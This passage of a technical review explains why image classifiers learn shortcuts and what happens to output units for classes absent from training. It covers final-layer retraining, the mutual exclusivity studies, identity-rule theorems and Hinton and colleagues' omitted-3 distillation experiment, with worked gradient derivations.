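Retraining the final layer is a form of probing. It shows that the intended cue can be decoded from the network's features, but not that training on the biased task put it there. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection that includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 per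 cent. A new linear classifier on the same features still recovered the harder cue well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. It could recover the car or truck cue too if the digit did not match the label in 1 or 5 per cent of the training images.

These results narrow the disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen. A new final layer can correct a shortcut if the intended cue is fairly easy or the training data include some exceptions to the shortcut. If there are no exceptions and the intended cue is much harder, the features may lack the information a new final layer would need to correct the shortcut.

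Retraining the final layer also has limits when a network has learned both cues. An ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of the images whose shape and texture conflicted. Training a new final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested final-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

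### The contribution of the earlier layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some parts of a network on "clean" data and the others on "skewed" data. A cue such as the background nearly always matched the label in the skewed data but was unrelated to it in the clean data. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They varied which blocks were trained on which data, then tested all the resulting networks on the same clean test set.

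They conclude that shortcut learning is spread through the network, with earlier blocks mostly encoding the shortcut and later blocks mostly losing the intended cue. The claim about later blocks needs care, because they attribute 67 to 88 per cent of this "core feature forgetting" to the final layer. They define this figure as the share of the extra error that disappears when the final layer trains on clean data while the earlier blocks train on skewed data, so it supports retraining the final layer.

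The opposite combination gives the strongest evidence that the earlier layers matter. When those layers had been trained on clean data, training the final layer on skewed data usually added almost no error. The table shows three cases. Its two middle columns are estimates based on the error rates and percentages that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Task and network | All layers clean | Clean features, skewed final layer | Skewed features, clean final layer | All layers skewed |
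|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark, DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 17.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 20.8% |

A skewed final layer by itself did the most damage in the CelebA network. In all three cases, however, a large error required both skewed features and a skewed final layer, possibly because features trained on clean data make the intended cue so available that the final layer relies little on the shortcut.

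A final layer trained on clean data also fails to protect a network if the earlier layers can adapt to it. On the watermark task, Tsoy and Konstantinov took the final layer from a network training on clean data and trained all the earlier blocks on skewed data. This removed at most about 4 per cent of the extra error. The earlier blocks could still learn to feed the watermark into a final layer that had never trained on it.

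Which blocks encoded the shortcut also depended on the task. The middle blocks contributed most for the watermark, and the block just before the final layer contributed most for gender in CelebA. Because only the training data differ, this design can establish how each block's training data affect accuracy, but it cannot show which activations carry the shortcut. It also requires a clean version of the dataset, which engineers rarely have.

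In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) examined the neurons that feed into the final layer. For each neuron, they used GradCAM to mark the image regions that most affected it. The neuron's "spurious score" is the share of the marked area that overlaps with the shortcut, averaged over 50 training images.

The main dataset was ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set but never beside malignant ones. The hardest test group was malignant lesions with a patch added to the image. The table shows the results of retraining the final layer or pruning connections throughout the network.

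| Network | Change | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 37% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 | New final layer | 71% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | Pruning throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | None | 16% | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | New final layer | 76% | 0.26 |

The new final layer greatly improved accuracy but did not select neurons that did not respond to the patch. Le and colleagues conclude that it combines the neurons differently without eliminating the shortcut. Their score supports this conclusion for the features the layer uses, but the layer's output may still not depend on the patch. If one neuron responds to the lesion plus the patch and another responds to the patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lesion. The final layer may therefore need a neuron with a high spurious score to cancel the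 shortcut.

The score also measures where a neuron's evidence lies in the image, not what the neuron computes or how the final layer uses it. This matters most for transformers, whose neurons responded to wide areas of the image and so scored low even though the networks relied heavily on the patch. Le and colleagues found no clear set of patch neurons to remove from them. ResNet-18 did have such neurons, but disconnecting the highest-scoring ones from the final layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 37 to 40 per cent.

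Removing a shortcut from the earlier layers can also impair the network's use of the intended cue. Le and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 using data that excluded benign images with patches, aiming to remove the connections that responded to the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to about 49 per cent, which suggests that some of the pruned connections had also helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

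## What happens to a class with an output unit but no training examples

A classifier can have an output unit for a class that never occurs in its training data, like the ten-output digit classifier trained on only nine digits. Training still changes the missing digit's class row and class bias in ways that lower its score, so the trained network hardly ever chooses that digit, whatever information the network's features contain.

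### The gradients for an absent class

As before, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k is q_k − p_k, the output minus the target. Since z_k = W_k·h + b_k, the derivatives with respect to the row and the bias are:

∂L/∂W_k = (q_k − p_k)h

∂L/∂b_k = q_k − p_k

An absent class has a target of 0 in every example, so the derivative for its bias is q_k, which is always positive. With a learning rate of η, each example lowers the bias by ηq_k and subtracts ηq_k h from the class's weight row. If the features come from ReLU units, they are never negative, so no weight in the row can rise. If some features are negative, individual weights can rise, but the update still lowers the absent class's logit for that example.

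Suppose all ten outputs start at a probability of 0.1 and the nine classes in the training data are equally common. With a learning rate of η, the absent class's bias falls by 0.1η in the first step. Each of the other classes has an average target of 1/9, or about 0.111, so its bias rises by about 0.011η. The nine increases add up to 0.1η and balance the decrease, because the outputs and the targets both sum to 1.

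Training lowers the absent class's probability more slowly as that probability falls. If the readout had only biases and the learning rate were 0.1, the probability would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.8 per cent after 1,000 steps and 0.09 per cent after 10,000, but it would never reach zero. In a full network, changes to the weights also lower it.

Training on the other digits lowers the absent class's logit even for images of that class. At the end of training, the absent class's output weights equal their random starting values minus a weighted sum of the features of all the training images. Each training image, with features h_t, has therefore changed the logit of a new image with features h by an amount proportional to −(h_t·h + 1), where the 1 comes from the bias. With ReLU features, h_t·h cannot be negative, so every training image lowers the logit. If the missing digit is 8, an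 image of an 8 gets a lower "8" logit the more its features overlap with those of the 3s and 9s in the training set.

The absent class also has a small effect on the earlier layers. Its term in the derivative with respect to the features is q_k W_k, which pushes the features of the training images away from W_k. This term shrinks as q_k approaches zero, and no training example makes it push the features towards W_k. The earlier layers can learn features that would help to recognise an 8 only from the other nine digits.

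### Marcus's argument about independent outputs

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) made a more general argument about units that training never activates. He was criticising models of human thought built from networks of simple units without explicit rules. People who learn a rule such as "the output is the same as the input" readily apply it to new cases, and Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time could not.

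One of his networks, with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, had to copy a ten-digit binary number. It succeeded when he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed to extend the rule to odd numbers. Given ten ones, for example, it output nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

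Marcus explained the failure by the equations of backpropagation. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit that the connection comes from, so the weights leaving an input unit that is always 0 never change. For a weight that feeds output unit j, the update is:

learning rate × (target_j − output_j) × output_j × (1 − output_j) × activation of the sending unit

No other output unit appears in this equation, so training nine output units to copy their digits does not train the weights of the tenth. Marcus calls this output independence and compares such a network to a set of separate classifiers.

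His equation is for logistic units, each of which has its own probability. Softmax outputs are less independent because q_k depends on all the logits, but this affects only the size of the absent class's update, which is still downward. All the outputs also share the hidden layers, so training nine of them can change the features that the tenth receives. Output independence applies only to the weights between those features and the tenth output.

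Marcus also showed that further training can suppress an output that has already generalised correctly. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan". When he gave it "John blickets", where "blickets" is an invented verb, it activated "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70 each. He then trained it on "John blickets Susan" but not on "John blickets Mary", and the activation of "Mary" after "John blickets" gradually fell. A person who read "John blickets Susan" would be at least as willing as before to accept "John blickets Mary".

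Training the network on another task first did not solve the problem either. Marcus taught the copying network to copy all ten digits, then trained it to reverse their order using only even numbers. The reversed numbers all began with 0, so the first output unit never had to be active in the new task. The network did not learn to reverse odd numbers, even though it had already learned to use every input and output unit.

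Marcus accepts that these answers are reasonable inferences from the training data. In the copying task, for instance, the last digit of the output was never 1 during training. He objects that people infer something else.

### New words and unused outputs

Children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object they have no name for, which psychologists call the mutual exclusivity bias. For example, a child who knows the word "cup" and hears "Show me the dax" while looking at a cup and an unfamiliar object will usually pick the unfamiliar object. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested whether ordinary networks have this bias.

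Each network had 100 input units for words and 100 output units for objects, with words and objects paired at random, one to one. The networks trained on 90 of the pairs, which left ten new words and ten unused objects. The training data didn't show which new word went with which unused object, but a network could have learned that a new word goes with one of the unused objects. The mutual exclusivity score is the total probability that a network gives to the ten unused outputs, averaged over the ten new words. A perfect score is 1, and a network that gives every object the same probability scores 0.1.

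Gandhi and Lake tested more than 400 models, with and without a hidden layer, varying the embedding size, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and regulariser. None came close to a score of 1. In almost all of them, the score fell during training until most or all of the probability was on familiar objects. A penalty on confident predictions kept the score at its untrained level but lowered the network's confidence on the words it had learned. Training on thousands of pairs did not produce a mutual exclusivity bias. Removing the bias units did not either, which fits the gradients, because the class rows can lower an unused output even without a bias unit. Recurrent networks that translated sequences of words into sequences of objects behaved the same way.

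Gandhi and Lake argue that the best activation for an unused output is zero, since any probability it receives leaves less for the right answer. The 90 pairs are good evidence for a one-to-one rule, but applying that rule to an unused output never lowers the cross-entropy loss during training. The test also gives little information about feature quality, because a new word's input unit was never active in training, so its connections were not trained on any examples.

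Gandhi and Lake also trained classifiers on images from Omniglot, which has 1,623 classes of handwritten characters, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Some classes were much more common than others, so new ones kept appearing long after training began. The table shows how many training images it took for the actual share of images from new classes to fall below each level, and how many it took for the classifier's total probability for those classes to fall below the same level.

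| Images and measure | Below 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, actual share of new classes | 24,304 | 99,248 | 160,608 |
| Omniglot, classifier's probability for them | 2,144 | 22,912 | 43,328 |
| ImageNet, actual share of new classes | 1,280 | 8,448 | 111,872 |
| ImageNet, classifier's probability for them | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,960 |

The classifiers ruled out new classes much too early, except at the highest level on ImageNet. In another test on Omniglot, Gandhi and Lake added a constant to the logits of all unseen classes when an image came from one of them. A constant of 5 reduced the loss on these images, and larger constants did not reduce it further. This method requires knowing in advance which images come from unseen classes, so the test shows how much a novelty signal would help, but not whether a network could produce one.

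### When networks do choose the new object

*Deep daxes* (Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, 2020) reports conditions under which networks do match new words with new objects. The networks represented every word and every object as a vector of 200 numbers in a shared space, and used the cosine of the angle between two vectors to measure how well a word and an object matched. They had no separate output unit for each object.

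Training increased the similarity between words and objects that occurred together and reduced it for randomly mismatched pairs. One version created mismatches by pairing a word with a wrong object, so objects competed for each word. Another paired an object with a wrong word, so words competed for each object. A third version used both kinds of mismatch. New words and objects could appear in mismatched pairs but never in correct ones.

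Gulordava and colleagues tested the networks on scenes with one new object and two familiar ones, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They compared two ways of choosing an object. One picks the object most similar to the new word. The other uses Bayes' rule to find the object a speaker would be most likely to call by that word, given the other words available. The data came from annotated recordings of adults talking to children.

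| Competition during training | Accuracy, most similar object | Accuracy, Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Among objects | 37% | 80% |
| Among words | 67% | 78% |
| Both | 87% | 90% |

The differences depend on which word-object pairs training pushes apart. Competition among words pushes familiar objects away from every word that does not name them, including "dax", so the new object is the best match for "dax". Competition among objects pushes the new object away from familiar words but does not separate "dax" from familiar objects, so picking the most similar object works little better than chance. Applying Bayes' rule can still identify the new object, because each familiar object has a word that fits it better than "dax" does.

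A softmax over objects, as in Gandhi and Lake's networks, also makes objects compete for each word. Gulordava and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they used a softmax. A network can therefore give unused objects low probabilities because of how it chooses, even when its similarities contain enough information for a better choice. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gulordava and colleagues' networks chose among three objects and Gandhi and Lake's among 100. Gulordava and colleagues also found that on photographs, the bias helps only if the network distinguishes the objects well enough.

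### A theorem about identity rules

After learning that AA, GG and MM are good words and that AG, LM and GL are bad ones, most people would say that YY is good and YZ is bad, even though no example contained a Y or a Z. Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* that some learning algorithms cannot make this distinction. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) extended the result in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random batch of examples.

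Let L(D, w) be the rating that an algorithm gives to the word w after training on the dataset D. Let τ be an operation that changes a Y in second place to a Z and a Z in second place to a Y, and leaves all other words alone. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D, meaning that the operation leaves the training data unchanged. This holds here because no training word contains a Y or a Z.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), meaning that applying the operation to both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged.

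The proof takes one line:

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

The algorithm therefore gives YY and YZ the same rating, so it has not learned the rule.

Whether a neural network meets the second condition depends on how the experimenter encodes the letters. In a one-hot code, each letter has its own input unit, which is 1 for that letter and 0 for all others, so τ swaps two input units. Both units' initial weights are random draws from the same distribution, and the training procedure treats both units the same way. A single network may still rate YY above YZ because of its starting weights, but over many runs the two ratings have the same distribution.

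Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove this for any code in which τ acts as a rotation or reflection of the input vectors. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a matching rotation of the weights can cancel a rotation of the inputs. If the initial weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the rotated weights are as probable as the originals. Each step of gradient descent preserves the match between the two rotations, as does a penalty on the squared weights.

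Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 words with two different letters, repeating each experiment 40 times. With one-hot codes, and with random codes whose vectors were all at right angles, the ratings of new words showed no sign of the rule. When each letter was a random combination of three active units out of 26, the networks generalised partially, rating YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY on average. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, showed the same pattern more weakly.

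The theorem's reasoning about new inputs also applies to unused outputs. Suppose an engineer trains a ten-output digit classifier without any 8s or 9s. Swapping its "8" and "9" outputs would change neither the training data nor the distribution of the initial weights. Over many training runs, the two outputs must therefore have the same distribution of scores on an image of an 8. Even with perfect features, the network could score the correct output higher only by chance, because nothing in training links either output to its digit.

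### Distributed codes and shared outputs

One reply to Marcus is that the limit comes from giving each item its own unit. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over several units that it shares with other items. If each letter activates three of 26 units, each unit has about a 95 per cent chance of being active for at least one of 24 letters with random patterns. Most of the weights that process a Y have therefore already changed in response to other letters, which explains why Brugiapaglia and colleagues' networks could generalise at all.

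Classes can also share output weights. Suppose a classifier has four classes, red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, but no training images of blue squares. If each class has its own row of output weights, training only pushes the blue-square output down. The classifier could instead compute one score for each colour and one for each shape, and add them to get the logits. The softmax probability of "blue square" is then the probability of "blue" times the probability of "square". Blue circles train the score for blue and red squares train the score for square, so the classifier can recognise a blue square if it still detects both properties when they appear together.

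Marcus anticipated the argument from distributed codes and raised two objections. First, new items may have properties that never occurred in training, and the units for those properties are also untrained. Second, patterns that share units can become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. In his example, a network names family members by activating units 1 and 2 for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. If all four units are active, the answer could be Arthur and Victoria or Penny and Mike.

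The second objection matters less for a classifier that must choose one class. The first still applies, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues formalise it. For any code, they construct pairs of input vectors at right angles to all the training letters. A network with a standard squared-weight penalty cannot determine whether the two vectors in such a pair are identical. These vectors need not encode actual letters, so the result does not rule out generalisation to real letters.

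Marcus adds that if a network generalises only because someone chose the right code, its success is due to the code rather than the network's architecture. This is a serious objection to a theory of how people think, but an engineer who only wants the classifier to work can accept it and choose a better code.

### What failure on an unused output shows about the features

We can infer almost nothing about a network's features from its failure to choose an absent class. Suppose the missing digit is 8 and one feature detects it perfectly, with a value of 1 for every 8 and 0 for every other digit. That feature would be 0 on every training image. Each weight's update is proportional to the value of its feature, so this feature's weights would keep their random initial values for all ten classes, and the final layer would never learn to use it.

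Good features for the absent class could also combine features that the other digits use, such as loops and crossings. Training would then change the weights on these shared features, but only to distinguish the other nine digits and to lower the "8" output.

Zero accuracy on 8s also doesn't show that a network's features can separate 8s from 3s, because a network whose features cannot separate them would score about zero too. To find out which kind of features a network has, an experimenter needs a readout that has been given some information about 8s. The student in Hinton and colleagues' distillation experiment had this kind of information about the digit missing from its training data, because the teacher's soft targets gave that digit small positive probabilities instead of zeros.

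Success would be more informative. If a network without any such information chose the "8" output for most 8s and for few other images, its features would have to separate 8s from the rest to some extent.

### Drift towards a constant guess

When a network sees an image of a class it never trained on, it still has to divide its probability among its outputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often approach a constant. The constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when the network ignores its input:

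f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

The constant prediction that minimizes cross-entropy gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. A classifier trained on nine equally common digits would therefore drift towards a probability of 1/9 for each of them and 0 for the absent one. Even a network that had lost all information about its input would not choose the absent class.

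Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. To measure how unusual a set of test inputs was, they trained a small model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. Predictions generally came closer to the constant as the inputs became more unusual, for example when the experimenters added noise to photographs or replaced them with sketches. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

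They argue that this happens because unusual inputs produce smaller signals in the later layers. Training adapts each weight matrix to the few directions in which the training data's features vary most. Features of unusual inputs lie partly outside these directions, so each multiplication passes on less of them. As the features h shrink towards zero, the logits Wh + b approach the biases b. In the cat, dog and bird example from the first section, the biases are 0, 0 and 1, so a photograph with no active features would get a 58 per cent probability for "bird".

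Kang and colleagues measured both parts of this explanation in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The signals in the later layers shrank as the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. When they replaced the signal near the end of the network with zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the optimal constant.

A related theorem covers a simplified two-class network with a bias only in the final layer. In that network, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant only if the two classes appear in about the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set, which the theorem does not guarantee.

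In one experiment, a classifier could either name a class or abstain. It received 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best action for every training image was to name its class, so the "abstain" output had no training examples. A network trained with cross-entropy to predict the best action almost never abstained, even on very unusual inputs.

Another network was trained to predict the reward for each action. The target for abstaining was 0 points on every image, while naming the same class for every CIFAR-10 image would average −3.5 points, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. This network abstained more often as the inputs became more unusual. Whether training suppresses an output that is never correct therefore depends on the loss function.

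These experiments are only indirect evidence about absent classes. Kang and colleagues assumed that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so a noisy photograph of a car is still a car, and the network has still been trained on cars. An image of a missing digit, however, may be clear and made of the same pen strokes as the other digits, in which case its features need not shrink much.

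### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposed a related explanation of how classifiers detect new kinds of object. Some of the most successful methods treat an image as new if its logits are low. According to the hypothesis, the logits are low because the image lacks features that the network learned for familiar classes, not because the network detects anything new in the image.

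In support, Dietterich and Guyer note that images of new classes tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms and fewer highly active features. Kang and colleagues' measurements of shrinking signals fit this pattern. Neither finding proves that a network has no features specific to the new object, because a few such features could be active while total activity falls. But the gradients suggest why these features would contribute little useful information to the logits. A feature that was zero throughout training still has random weights in the final layer, whereas training has shaped the weights on familiar features.

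The hypothesis predicts that a familiar object can hide a new one. If a photograph contains both a dog and an animal from an unknown class, the dog activates familiar features and the logits are high, so a method that uses low logits to detect unknown classes would miss the unknown animal.

New classes that resemble training classes cause a similar problem, which Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) describe as a "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. The network mistakes the new class for the training class it resembles, with high confidence. Lang and colleagues arranged new classes by their distance from the training classes in a hierarchy of labels, because closer ones are harder to detect as new.

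Leaving 8s out of training probably produces something closer to this case than to the constant guess, because 8s share their loops with 3s, 6s and 9s. The network may confidently classify an 8 as a 3. That would show that its features respond to something in the image, but it would not be enough to show whether they also distinguish 8s from 3s.

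## Recognising a digit that the student was never shown

Training on ordinary labels only lowers a classifier's output for a class that has no examples. The soft targets used in distillation can also raise it, which is how Hinton and colleagues' student network learned to recognise 3s without any in its transfer set.

### The omitted-3 experiment

The teacher was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units. Hinton and colleagues trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training images, including the 3s. To help it generalise, they shifted the images by up to two pixels, limited the size of the weights and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images.

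The student had two hidden layers of 800 units, and its training used neither dropout nor shifted images. Trained on ordinary labels for all ten digits, it made 146 errors. Adding the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20 reduced this to 74. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's slides *Dark knowledge* specify that this student trained on both the soft targets and the true labels.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, which left about 54,000 images. In a harder version, they kept only the 7s and 8s, about 12,000 images. They did not report a separate temperature for these two runs or the weight given to the true labels. After training, they adjusted only one or two class biases.

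| Transfer set | Change to biases after training | Errors on all 10,000 test images | Errors on the 1,010 test 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the 3s | None | 206 | 133 |
| All but the 3s | "3" raised by 3.5 | 109 | 14 |
| Only 7s and 8s | None | 47.3% | Not reported |
| Only 7s and 8s | "7" and "8" lowered by 7.6 | 13.2% | Not reported |

Even before the correction, the student trained without 3s classified 86.8 per cent of the test 3s correctly. Raising the bias increased this to 98.6 per cent, removing 119 errors on 3s but adding 22 on the other digits.

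About a fifth of the test images are 7s or 8s, so a network that recognised only those two digits would have an error rate of about 80 per cent. The student must therefore have recognised at least 41 per cent of the images of the other eight digits before the correction, and at least 83 per cent after it.

### How 5s and 8s train the output for 3

At temperature T, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k is:

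∂L/∂z_k = (q_k − p_k) / T

Here q_k is the student's probability for class k and p_k is the teacher's, both at temperature T. The update therefore raises the logit for "3" whenever the student's probability for "3" is lower than the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher classifies two 8s, one of which looks rather like a 3. Its logit for "8" is 14 on both images, and its logits for all digits other than 3 and 8 are 0. The student currently gives "3" a probability of 0.1 at a temperature of 20.

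| Image | Teacher's logit for "3" | Teacher's probability of "3" at T = 1 | Teacher's probability of "3" at T = 20 | Student minus teacher at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that resembles a 3 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.119 | −0.019 |
| 8 that does not | −2 | 0.0000001 | 0.083 | +0.017 |

The first image raises the student's logit for "3" and moves the class row for 3 towards that image's features, while the second lowers the logit and moves the row away from its own features. Together, the updates increase the weights on the features that make the first 8 look more like a 3 than the second. With ordinary labels, the difference would be +0.1 for both images.

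Hinton and colleagues describe a 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 for which these probabilities are reversed. At a temperature of 1, both probabilities are so close to zero that the difference between them has almost no effect on the loss. Raising the temperature makes them large enough for the difference to affect training.

With soft targets, training on an 8 that resembles a 3 can also make the output for 3 pull the earlier layers' features towards the row of output weights for 3 instead of pushing them away.

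### From soft targets to matching logits

At high temperatures, distillation approaches a simpler task, which is to copy the teacher's logits. For small x, e^x is approximately 1 + x. Let v_k be the teacher's logits and N the number of classes, and suppose that each network's logits add up to zero on every image. If T is large compared with the logits, the probabilities are roughly:

q_k ≈ (1 + z_k/T) / N and p_k ≈ (1 + v_k/T) / N

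Substituting these into the derivative gives:

∂L/∂z_k ≈ (z_k − v_k) / (NT²)

Apart from the constant factor, this is the derivative of ½(z_k − v_k)², so the student fits the teacher's logits by least squares. The logit for "3" counts as much as any other, even though no image shows a 3.

The approximation works fairly well in the example. The first 8 has an average teacher logit of 2, so its logit for "3" is 4 after subtracting the average. The formula gives "3" a probability of 0.120, and the exact value is 0.119. It is less accurate for "8", giving 0.160 instead of 0.177.

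Copying all of the teacher's logits is not always best. Hinton and colleagues note that the teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so these may be noisy. Lower temperatures give them less weight. When the student had 300 or more units in each hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results on the full set of digits. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

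### Why the other digits can determine the whole class row

Copying the teacher's logit for "3" on images of other digits can fix its value on actual 3s as well. Suppose the student has two features and the teacher's logit for "3" is 2h₁ + 3h₂ − 4. The transfer set contains three images:

- a 1 with features (0, 0), for which the teacher's logit is −4
- an 8 with features (2, 0), for which it is 0
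- a 5 with features (0, 1), for which it is −1

The student can match the teacher on the 1 only if its bias is −4. Matching it on the 8 then requires a first weight of 2, and matching it on the 5 requires a second weight of 3. The student now has the teacher's formula. If a real 3 has the features (2, 2), the student's logit for "3" will be 6, which is higher than for any training image.

The general argument takes two steps. Suppose some weights u and a constant c reproduce the teacher's logit for "3" exactly from the student's features. If the student also matches that logit on every transfer image t, then:

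(W_3 − u)·h_t + (b_3 − c) = 0

If the transfer images' feature vectors, each extended by a 1 for the bias, span the whole space, the only solution is W_3 = u and b_3 = c. The student's logit for "3" then equals the teacher's on every possible image.

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a version of this for a linear teacher and student with two classes. If there are at least as many training inputs as weights, gradient descent almost surely recovers the teacher's weights exactly. If there are fewer inputs and the student's weights start at zero, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the space spanned by the inputs. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to other initial weights and shows that training never changes the student's weights in directions outside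 that space.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested the same threshold on random inputs with random labels. A linear teacher with 1,600 weights memorised the whole dataset. They fitted a student by least squares to the teacher's logits on 80 per cent of the dataset and tested it on the rest. Its test accuracy reached 99 per cent with about 1,610 training examples, just over the number of weights. Since the labels were random, the student could not have predicted them from any pattern in the data.

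In the omitted-3 experiment, each class had 801 final-layer parameters, so even 12,000 images were more than enough, let alone 54,000, but they might not have covered every direction in feature space well. A feature active only on 3s would be zero on the whole transfer set, so neither soft targets nor ordinary labels could train its weights. The student's features also might not be able to reproduce the teacher's logits exactly. The argument therefore explains how the transfer is possible but does not predict 98.6 per cent accuracy.

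The argument also does not require trained features. A student with a wide random layer and a trained readout could learn a readout row for 3 in the same way, and random features already work well on MNIST. The student's success shows that its features can separate 3s from other digits, but not that distillation created those features.

### Why the bias ends up too low

An exact match would give the student the right bias too. Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the errors on 3s to a bias that is much too low, but they do not explain why it is so low. The likely reason is that the match is only approximate and the transfer set contains no images on which the logit for "3" should be the highest.

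The teacher's logit for "3" is low on most images of other digits. The student can fit this low average by lowering its bias for "3", which lowers the logit equally on every image. The output weights for "3" then have to raise the logit on images that resemble a 3. Few images in the transfer set resemble one closely, so the loss depends little on whether the weights raise the logit enough. Any shortfall is likely to be greatest on actual 3s, which lie beyond the range of the training images.

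A high temperature also means that such an error adds little to the training loss. At T = 20, lowering a logit by 3.5 divides its exponential by only 1.19, so the probabilities used in training hardly change. But the predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and a shift of 3.5 can easily change which class that is.

True labels add to the problem if they are included in the student's loss, because their target for "3" is always 0. In the run with only 7s and 8s, the teacher's highest logit was nearly always for one of those two digits, so the student's biases for 7 and 8 ended up too high relative to the other eight. Since only the differences between logits matter, lowering these two biases by 7.6 has the same effect as raising the other eight by 7.6.

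### Does tuning the bias on test data weaken the claim?

Hinton and colleagues chose the changes of 3.5 and 7.6 because they gave the best overall accuracy on the test set. This is normally a mistake, because a network tuned on the test images will score higher on them than on new ones. But they tuned only one number in each run, on 10,000 images, so the exaggeration is probably small.

A more serious concern is that a large enough bias would make the network label every image a 3, getting every 3 right but nearly 90 per cent of the whole test set wrong. The corrected student's 98.6 per cent accuracy on 3s is impressive only because it made just 95 errors on the other 8,990 digits. Adding the same constant to the logit for "3" on every image cannot change how the images rank by that logit, so the student must have learned most of what separates 3s from other digits before the correction.

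The correction uses information the student lacked, because the best bias depends on how common 3s are and how much too low their logits are. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the student learned to distinguish 3s, but not that it learned how readily to predict them. The 86.8 per cent accuracy before the correction is the fairer measure of how the student performs without further help.

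For a related problem, Hinton and colleagues calculated a correction from class frequencies instead. They trained specialist networks on data that oversampled certain classes, then added the logarithm of the oversampling factor to the logit for all other classes combined. That formula does not directly apply to the missing 3s, because a class with no examples would need an infinite correction.

### Two reproductions

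*MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, a 2026 reproduction, chose the bias without using test images. It raised the bias for 3 until the student's average probability for "3" on a sample of 5,000 training images matched the digit's share of the full training set, about 10.2 per cent. This method needs no labels for individual images, but it needs unlabelled 3s and an estimate of how common they are.

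Foffano, Patil and Scholman, in *The Reproduction of “Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network”*, repeated the experiment without correcting the bias. They trained the student for 1,000 passes through the data, using both soft targets and true labels.

| Experiment | Teacher's test errors | Student's labels | Accuracy on 3s before correction | Change to bias for 3 | Accuracy on 3s after correction |
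|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | 67 | Soft targets, weight of true labels not stated | 86.8% | +3.5 | 98.6% |
| Foffano and colleagues | 58 | Soft targets and true labels | 91.9% | None | – |
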